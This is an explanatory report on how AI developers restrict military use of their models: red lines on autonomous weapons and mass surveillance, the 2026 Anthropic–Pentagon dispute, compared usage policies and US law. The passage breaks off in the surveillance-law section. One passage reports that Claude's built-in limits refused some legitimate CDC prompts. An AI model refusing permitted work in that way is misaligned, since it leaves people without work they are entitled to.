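# AI developers' remaining bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance

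## What is an AI developer's red line, and where can it be written?

In February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to let the military use its AI model Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on weapons that kill without human control and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain federal contracts on national security grounds.

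Restrictions like these are called red lines. A red line is a use that a developer says it will not permit, either for any customer or for a named class of customers such as the military. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two uses and adds a third, high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. On its own, a red line is only a statement of intent. How far it binds a customer depends on where the developer has written it. It can be written into a public usage policy, a negotiated contract, the model's training, or the filters and monitoring around the model.

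### Policy, contract, training and filters

A usage policy is the developer's set of rules on what customers may do with a model. The developer writes the public version alone and can rewrite it alone. Anyone can read it, but an outsider has no way of knowing whether a customer obeys it, and a government customer may be working under different rules from everyone else. The Pentagon was. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy that covered military work with Claude had fewer restrictions by January 2026 than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. (The order, of August 2026, went largely Anthropic's way, but a month later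 a federal appeals court upheld a supply-chain designation of the company, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).)

Once a customer has agreed to such rules in a negotiated contract, both parties must agree to change them, which is why the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic for new terms. If the customer breaks the contract, the developer can end it, as OpenAI says it could do under its own agreement. But the developer first has to find out about the breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's limit on the Pentagon was "purely contractual", that the company could not enforce it by technical means, and that it could not see what military users typed into Claude. Detecting a breach was therefore up to the Pentagon and the contractors running its systems,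 unless someone leaked the information.

A developer can build a ban into a model by training it to decline certain requests. The model will then tend to decline them wherever it runs, even if nobody is monitoring it, and the developer may never learn of a refusal. Changing this behavior permanently requires a newly trained model. The court found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, so a developer cannot add a ban to a model it has already delivered. On military systems, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers must test each replacement before anyone may use it in operations, which gives the customer a say in any change. Built-in limits can also block work that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and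 its partners arranged suitable access.

Filters and monitors are software separate from the model. They score its inputs and outputs, and they can block a request or record it for review. Developers often call the combination of training, filters and monitoring a safety stack. One party may operate the filters, and so be able to change them, while another can read the logs and see a breach. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. OpenAI describes a different arrangement for its classified work, in which the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the filters, and company staff with security clearances stay involved.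 It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI published this description while it was defending the deal.

Outsiders can easily confuse these places. During the dispute, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's two bans were both in its contract terms and in safeguards built into Claude. According to the later court record, some of the commercial model's protections do carry over to Claude Gov, but the two bans had no technical enforcement. Anthropic had a motive to stress how little control it had, since the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage a deployed model, but the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

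### Which weapons count as autonomous

The wording of a ban matters as much as where it is written, and "autonomous weapon" has no agreed meaning. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats this as a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans. The most useful starting point is the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). This is what most people mean by a fully autonomous weapon, or one with the human "out of the loop".

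*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes Pentagon investment in projects to mass-produce drones that communicate with each other and can keep striking targets after they lose contact with their operators. Once contact is lost, no person can approve the next strike. A drone that then chooses its next target itself is a fully autonomous weapon, but one that only finishes an attack on a target a person had already chosen is not.

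In a partially autonomous weapon, software does part of the work and a human still decides on the attack. For example, a drone pilot marks a vehicle on a screen and software then steers the drone into it. Anthropic does not object to these weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called partially autonomous weapons "like those used today in Ukraine" vital to the defense of democracy in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The directive also recognizes supervised weapons, which pick targets and fire while an operator watches and can stop them.

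AI targeting support sits between the partially and the fully autonomous weapon. The software runs outside the weapon and does much of the choosing, and a person approves. The main American example is Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models search live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user checks the label and selects the target. The system then proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, ranked by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen.

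A person decides at each of those steps, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover Maven. How meaningful that person's approval is depends on how much time they have. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the program, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and about 5,000 afterward. The higher rate averages one target every 17 seconds, though many people share the work. The military maintains that commanders still make the final decision, but Manson says the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding.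 Toh and Ayoub also worry that operators will become too willing to defer to the software's recommendations. At some speed, human approval is barely a check at all, and none of the definitions above specifies that speed.

### How a language model gets near a weapon

A large language model such as Claude or ChatGPT mainly produces text and computer code, so it usually contributes to weapon systems indirectly, starting with intelligence analysis. Militaries collect far more information than their analysts can review. A model can summarize reports, answer an analyst's questions in plain English and find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image-recognition software. Claude was the first model of its class on classified networks and has done this work inside Maven. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that the military has used it there to speed up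 target analysis, produce other intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios. According to press reports, the military also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

The same tools shade into recommending. In a Palantir demonstration from 2023, an analyst asks an AI assistant about conditions on the battlefield and gets back proposed courses of action, parts of which can go forward from the same screen. An analyst who can ask a model what the detections mean can also ask it which target to hit first. Hegseth wants to go further. A strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued over his signature on 9 January sets up a project to develop AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the military's term for the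 steps from finding a target to striking it.)

Commanding drones is the most direct route. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for technology that turns a commander's orders into the movements of a drone swarm. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful entry would use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. The human who gives the order still makes the decision in that design, but if the order is as vague as "clear that ridge", the model's translation also partly determines what gets attacked.

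None of this amounts to a language model choosing and killing targets by itself. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model within an autonomous weapon system. One practical obstacle is where the model runs. OpenAI argues that powering a fully autonomous weapon would require edge deployment, which means running the model on a device in the field, such as the drone itself, instead of in a data center. The argument is sound for a drone that has lost its link, because it can't reach a model in a data center. It is weaker for a weapon that stays connected, or for a model that picks the targets in advance.

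### What counts as mass domestic surveillance

Mass domestic surveillance is large-scale monitoring by a government of people within its own jurisdiction. US law has no settled definition, and the disagreement is mostly about data that the government buys. Brokers collect phone locations, browsing histories and purchase records from apps and advertisers, and agencies can buy this data without a warrant. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (July 2026) compiles what is publicly known about the military's purchases. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several military branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon says mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, and it does not count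 such purchases as surveillance. They plainly could count under a definition based on the outcome, however the data was acquired.

Collecting records has long been easier than reading them. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and antiwar groups at home, and they kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At that ratio, watching the whole country would have taken millions of agents. Computers reduced the need for agents well before language models existed. Software could link two databases, but generally only if they shared a detail such as a name or phone number, and analysts first had to sort the material into categories.

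Language models can read reports, transcripts and posts as they stand, and they can identify a person from what someone wrote and how. In research that Just Security describes, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some of the people in a set of interviews whose identifying details had been redacted. An analyst can also start from a trait, such as being likely to join a protest, and search the data for people who have it. Amodei writes that AI can assemble individually harmless records into a picture of any person's life, "automatically and at massive scale". A location ping, a donation and an angry post reveal little separately, and until recently nobody had the staff to put them together for everyone. The profiles may also be wrong, and an analyst can have more to fear from ignoring a flag than from acting on a false one.

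### The any-lawful-use clause

In his January memorandum, Hegseth also told officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, and called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". An any-lawful-use clause, sometimes worded as "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes", lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. Defense One (2026) explained that, for weapons, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a special, higher one.

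A ban that covers only illegal acts is compatible with a clause permitting all lawful uses. The clause never permitted those acts, so the ban takes nothing from the customer, and it gives the developer a contractual ground for leaving. A ban that covers even one legal use contradicts the clause, because the contract would both allow and forbid that use. Both of Anthropic's bans cover some legal uses. Agencies buy Americans' location records on the view that they don't need a warrant, and Amodei objects to AI surveillance built on such purchases, arguing that where it is legal, the law has not caught up. US policy also allows fully autonomous weapons under certain conditions. The standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can meet by assessing the area and deciding to launch, without anyone approving each strike.

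The dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about who decides how the military may use AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would ever hold "any veto power" over the department. His argument has merit, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government and that it may choose another supplier, but he did not accept that a company must sell its product for every legal use.

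The clause also lets the customer set the limit. The Pentagon's lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful, usually in secret, and some of the rules that restrain the military are policies that the executive branch can rewrite. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Such a revision can change what a bare any-lawful-use clause permits, but it doesn't alter a ban that spells out the forbidden use in its own words.

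## Which bans have developers dropped, and which remain in their public policies?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google each had a published rule against military or weapons work, and Anthropic had no published exception for national security customers. By February 2025, OpenAI and Google had deleted their rules, while Anthropic and Meta had kept theirs but exempted some government users. Several of the old bans still apply to ordinary customers, and a few have since become stricter.

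### The loosening of 2024 and early 2025

OpenAI was the first to drop a ban. Its usage policy had prohibited any "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January 2024 the company removed the ban on military use but, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI's policy update signals for the future of AI and military* (2024), kept narrower rules against using the service to "develop or use weapons" or to harm oneself or others. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) dates the previous version to February 2023, so the ban had been in that document for about eleven months. The changelog entry for January 2024 describes the revision as making the policy clearer and doesn't mention the military.

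After the change, an armed force could use OpenAI's models for anything except weapons. OpenAI later said its new work included helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools for people who defend critical networks, and a bioscience research partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Neither project involved building a weapon, but the DARPA work would have been hard to reconcile with the old wording.

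Anthropic kept its general rules but added an exception in June 2024 that lets it negotiate different limits with a government agency, to suit the agency's work and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. Its support page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, gives the example of allowing carefully selected agencies to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. In December 2025 Anthropic still stated there that all its other restrictions remained, including those on the design or use of weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

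Anthropic's public support page made the military's terms look stricter than they were. According to the court record described in the previous section, the policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations by January 2026. The mismatch may exist because the page covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in Anthropic's risk classification, and so did not describe the terms for its strongest models.

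Meta still bans military use of its Llama models but now allows exceptions. The terms for Llama 2, released in July 2023, prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3 repeats the clause. In November 2024, the company announced that US agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security. TechRadar reported that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had already built the model into its in-house AI system, and that Oracle was using it on aircraft maintenance documents. The ban is still in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* of 2025, so a start-up that builds a military product with Llama 4 breaks the terms unless Meta gives it permission, as it gave Lockheed Martin.

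Google made the oldest of these commitments in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. It published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technology intended to injure people, and technology for surveillance beyond international norms, according to CNN's *Google erases promise not to use AI technology for weapons or surveillance*. Google deleted the list in February 2025. In the new principles, it promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but doesn't name any application it rules out.

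Unlike the other three rules, all usage policies for customers, the pledge in Google's 2018 principles restricted Google itself, including what its engineers could build for a military client. Google's rules for customers had no weapons clause that could have partly replaced the pledge when Google deleted it.

Since then, some developers have tightened their rules for everyone else. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* required the company's approval for any national security or intelligence use, and OpenAI extended that requirement to law enforcement in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) kept its limits on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring by police. Anthropic expanded its weapons rules a year later, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. So the public rules and the government's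 terms have been moving in different directions, at least at these two firms.

### Weapons

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 has the most detailed weapons rules of any large developer. Customers may not use Claude to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons. They also may not use it to develop or operate software for a weapon's functions, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to mount weapons on drones and other unmanned vehicles. A separate rule in the policy's surveillance section prohibits "battlefield management".

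These rules apply whether or not a human approves the strike, so they are much broader than Anthropic's red line for the military, which covers only fully autonomous weapons. An ordinary customer could not use Claude to build a targeting system like Maven, although the military has used Claude inside Maven.

OpenAI's public rule is shorter and almost as broad. It prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The rule covers every weapon, so it includes autonomous weapons without naming them. Autonomy matters only for the government customers that OpenAI approves, who must follow a separate set of principles from July 2026. There, OpenAI prohibits systems that select and engage targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but says that uses related to targeting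 are "not categorically disallowed".

The responsible AI policy of AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, forbids customers to use its AI services "to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control". The policy has no general ban on developing weapons, so a customer may use the same services to design a missile. On a plain reading, either authorization or control is enough, so a commander who authorizes a drone's launch and then loses contact with it may still have complied. The policy covers Amazon's own models and those it provides from other companies. Some of the other companies' models are also subject to their makers' rules. For example, AWS's service terms require customers of the Claude platform it offers to follow Anthropic's usage policy as well.

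The version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services published in July 2025, last revised that April, does not mention weapons, but it prohibits use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Taken literally, that would exclude every weapon, but Microsoft has long supplied the Pentagon and evidently doesn't read it so strictly. A more specific clause forbids applications that make decisions or take actions "without appropriate human oversight" where the result may be physical harm to a person. A weapon that fires by itself seems to fall under that clause, although "appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as it does in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The code was still in use in 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records a June revision confirming that it also applies to other companies' models on Azure, Microsoft's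 cloud service.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule on developing weapons or selecting targets, though its ban on content that facilitates violence or violent extremism could cover some requests about weapons. The policy requires human supervision of automated decisions in high-risk areas, but its examples (employment, healthcare, finance, legal matters, housing, insurance and social welfare) do not include the use of force.

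xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had a weapons rule in its policy of 2 January 2025, which it has since replaced. In that version xAI prohibited the development of "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". It also had a general ban on critically harming human life. A customer designing a rifle or an armed drone would have had to work out from the general ban alone whether the project was allowed.

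### Surveillance and biometric tracking

Most of these policies ban tracking people without their consent, rather than banning mass surveillance by name. Google forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". Microsoft forbids ongoing surveillance and "persistent tracking" of anyone without valid consent, whether or not the data is biometric. These rules are in some ways wider than a ban on mass surveillance. The targets of government surveillance almost never consent, so a police force that used these services to follow one suspect under a warrant would break the rules as written. Google may, however, make exceptions for any customer when it decides that "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public".

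Anthropic's surveillance ban is the most specific. It prohibits tracking a person's location, movements, communications or associations without consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data". That phrase covers the phone locations and browsing records that agencies buy from brokers. An agency could argue that a ban on collecting data doesn't apply when a broker did the collecting, but Anthropic's policy also prohibits running the purchased records through Claude to follow someone. The policy also forbids facial recognition, predictive policing and building surveillance tools for those purposes. It permits aggregated or anonymized analysis, and tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on their own bank accounts.

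Amazon bans only "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification", so it allows any lawful surveillance. In a May letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) explained that its usage policies similarly prohibited mass domestic surveillance as a form of illegal activity. Since November 2026, its public policy has also required approved government customers to follow the July principles, which define and exclude mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI separately forbids all customers from monitoring or profiling people's private information without authorization, and from using biometrics to identify people in public spaces in real time.

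Some of the shared wording comes from European law. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s prohibited practices requirements* lists the Act's prohibited practices for customers, including some kinds of social scoring, predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality, and certain facial recognition databases. OpenAI's own policy has close equivalents of all three, as does Microsoft's code, which the company says it designed to fit rules such as the Act. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep these bans for commercial customers in Europe. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so developers lack that reason in defense work.

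### Police facial recognition

Microsoft and Amazon also have narrower bans aimed at police. In May 2024 Microsoft prohibited the use of its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition "by or for police departments in the United States". PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition* reported that an earlier version of the ban left out the words about facial recognition and so would have barred American police departments from the service altogether. Microsoft called the omission inadvertent and corrected it.

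The ban now covers all the AI services under Microsoft's code and applies to any "state or local police department in the United States", which leaves out federal agencies such as the FBI. A second rule forbids all law enforcement worldwide, including the FBI, from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. For example, an officer on patrol may not use a body camera to check passersby against a list of suspects. This rule does not stop an analyst from comparing a still photograph with a database.

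In June 2020 Amazon imposed a moratorium on police use of the face comparison feature in Rekognition, its image analysis service, in criminal investigations. The moratorium was still in Amazon's service terms in May 2026, with an exception for identifying or finding missing persons.

It is less clear whether the moratorium covers federal agencies. After a Justice Department disclosure showed that the FBI had a project involving Rekognition, Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered the bureau. A spokesperson replied that it was false to suggest the company had relaxed the ban and that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces, which did not settle the question. Some agencies appear to be exempt under Amazon's service terms, because another clause requires law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition in criminal investigations to publish a description of how they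 use facial recognition. The clause gives an FBI statement as an example.

### What a license can do once the weights are public

The rules described so far, except Meta's, mainly cover models that a company runs on its own or a partner's servers. Meta and several other developers also publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers. The developer then can't see the prompts, filter the answers or close the account, and can restrict use only through the license.

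A license gives permission to copy and use a model's weights on certain conditions. If a user breaks a condition, the developer can withdraw permission and go to court. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts use policies with model cards, the technical descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. A model card may list uses that the developer considers out of scope, but the list is not legally binding. xAI's license for the Grok 2 weights is revocable and permits commercial use only by users who follow xAI's use policy. Revoking a license does not delete the user's copy of the weights, so a user willing to ignore the terms can keep running the model.

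The effect of a license therefore depends on who the user is. A large defense contractor has lawyers, auditors and a government customer, and would take a serious risk by building a product on a model whose terms prohibit military use. Meta's permission in November 2024 was presumably valuable because it removed that risk. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* still invites government agencies and their partners to write to the company if the license prohibits their intended use. A foreign military has much less to fear from a lawsuit in an American court. When Meta opened Llama to US agencies, TechRadar noted that researchers had already found evidence of Chinese defense use of the model, which its terms banned.

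Even the legal threat depends on the developer finding out about a violation. Before most of these changes, developers disclosed little about enforcement, including for models they hosted themselves. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

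The French company Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released major models under standard open-source licenses, or close variants of them, that contain no rules on weapons or surveillance. Alibaba published its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 license in April 2025, and Mistral used the same license for Mistral Small 3. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT license with one added condition, that very large commercial services display the model's name. The four companies' hosted services have their own terms, but those terms don't restrict someone who has downloaded the weights.

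DeepSeek has also in effect dropped a ban, though the change drew little notice. The license for the weights of its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later the company released its R1 model under the MIT license, which has no such condition. The change is hard to reverse because DeepSeek cannot realistically restrict the copies of R1 that people already have, though it can restrict its next model.

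### The policies compared

The table gives the operative words of each policy for ordinary customers. "Silent" means the policy has no specific rule on the subject, although a general rule on harm or illegality may still apply.

| Developer and date of policy | Weapons development | Autonomous targeting | Surveillance or biometric tracking | Exception for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Banned: "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons" | Banned with all other targeting: "targeting, fire control, or engagement" | Banned: "target or track a person" without consent; facial recognition | Yes, by contract |
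| OpenAI, November 2026 | Banned: "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Covered by the weapons ban; separate principles for approved customers | Banned: "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces"; unauthorized monitoring and profiling | Yes, case by case |
| Google, December 2024 | Silent | Silent | Banned: "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | No separate one; a public-benefit exception is open to anyone |
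| Microsoft, April 2025 | Silent | Silent, but bans harmful actions "without appropriate human oversight" | Banned: "persistent tracking" without consent; facial recognition for US state and local police | Limited, for lawful inference of sensitive traits |
| Amazon, January 2025 | Silent | Banned: "a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control" | Only "unlawful tracking"; separate moratorium on police face comparison | None stated |
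| Meta, Llama 4, 2025 | Banned: "military, warfare" | Covered by the military ban | "Espionage" banned | Yes, on request |
| xAI, January 2025, since replaced | Biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons only | Silent | General duty to obey the law | None stated |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, open-weight licenses of 2025 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Not needed |

Limits on surveillance are the most common. Five companies with hosted services have them, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft prohibit tracking people without their consent, even when the tracking is legal. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have broad weapons bans. Rules specifically for autonomous weapons are rare. Amazon has the only one that applies to every customer, while OpenAI's applies to the government work it approves.

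The three firms with broad weapons bans are also the three with a procedure for exempting governments. Readers can therefore learn little from these firms' public policies about what a military customer may do, since militaries are the customers most likely to have different terms. Google has no such procedure for weapons work, but its public policy has no weapons ban that a military would need to be exempted from.

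## What does US law already forbid?

Some developers' bans cover only what the law already forbids. Amazon prohibits "unlawful tracking", for example, and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon lists surveillance laws that the military must follow when it uses the company's models. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. Several laws restrict domestic surveillance, but no court has decided whether an agency may buy Americans' phone locations without a warrant. A model can now analyze such data cheaply.

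### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest public version is from 2023. It is an order from the Pentagon to its own staff, not a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of April 2026 Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be.

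The law of war also applies, and the Pentagon cannot change it alone. It requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. It is unlawful to use any weapon, autonomous or not, in a place where it can't meet these requirements. No treaty bans weapons just for being autonomous. The United Nations had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, and Tan attributes the lack of progress partly to disagreement over what the term means.

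The directive counts a weapon that chooses its own targets as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. Homing missiles that lock on after launch usually count as semi-autonomous if the crew fires them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the chosen target.

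The boundary can be unclear during an attack. Tan gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it isn't clear whether they are still attacking the group a human selected or choosing new targets themselves.

Both kinds of weapon must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define the phrase. According to Tan, the US told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances. For instance, a ship's defenses may have only seconds to stop a missile over open sea, while a drone above a town has more time but many more people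 it could hit by mistake.

Another, more concrete clause requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or request more input from an operator. This would rule out a drone that attacked targets indefinitely, wherever it drifted, but could allow one that did so for an hour inside an area set by a commander, even if nobody approved its individual targets.

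### Reviews, exemptions and tests

An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval from senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the military uses the weapon in operations, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials must agree again. They check, among other things, that the weapon leaves room for human judgment, that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If the military later changes the algorithms or the intended targets so much that the weapon falls outside the original approval, the process starts over.

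Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by attacking equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

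None of these exemptions covers a weapon that picks out people and attacks them by itself. But the directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons, or systems that aren't weapons. The last exclusion could matter most for language models, since a model that recommends targets from a data center may not be part of any "weapon system". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would cover such a model.

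The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. A waiver removes only the review, so the requirements on human judgment and testing still apply.

Those testing rules cover every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including the exempt ones. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to fool it, and look for unexpected behavior. They must check that AI components are robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram them on new data. Later software changes require further testing to make sure safety features still work.

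It is hard to tell how well the Pentagon follows these rules. In 2023, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress now requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, as Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The office that oversees operational testing would lose two-thirds of its funding under this year's budget request, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

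### Does the directive keep a human in the loop?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require an operator to be in the loop whenever the military uses autonomous technology. It defines weapons that attack without further operator input and sets out how to get them approved. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier version. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive an operator had "always been in the loop" when the military used such technology.

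Officials have not always described the policy that way, either. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that someone would always be accountable. But when asked whether a human would be in the loop for every autonomous decision, he answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore."

The directive lets the three officials approve an offensive fully autonomous weapon without announcing it. Tan thinks the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorize any such weapon, which seems too strong given that power. There are no public reports that the US has deployed one, though Tan notes that the Pentagon has not directly denied it.

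### Who can change the directive, and has anyone?

The Pentagon can revise the directive without congressional approval, but the defense secretary must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the 2023 version. Experts told Breaking Defense that it mostly clarified the process and placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

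The Trump administration has started revising the directive again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version, although the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it. The 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules, but it may be out of date.

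Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that Hegseth's January memorandum on AI had "apparently removed" the human judgment requirement. This is probably a misreading. A strategy memo can leave out the standard, or push in the opposite direction, without cancelling the directive that contains it. The Congressional Research Service still described the standard as a requirement in April, and the White House would have had no reason to order an update to the directive in June if it were no longer in force.

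The memorandum doesn't say whether the new version should be looser or stricter. It calls for rigorous testing, but it also tells the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", which worries some Democrats in Congress. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update under President Biden, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he expects the military to want weapons that work reliably. He still thinks Congress should write into law the human role in decisions to use force, and a Senate defense bill would do part of that.

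### The main surveillance laws

The rules on surveillance are older and more scattered. Courts enforce some of them, while others are executive orders that a president can change.

The **Fourth Amendment** to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The government generally needs a warrant to search a home or tap a phone, and to get one it must show a judge probable cause to believe it will find evidence of a crime. In the 1970s, however, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they voluntarily give to a business, such as bank statements and dialed phone numbers. Under this **third-party doctrine**, the government could get such records from the business without a warrant.

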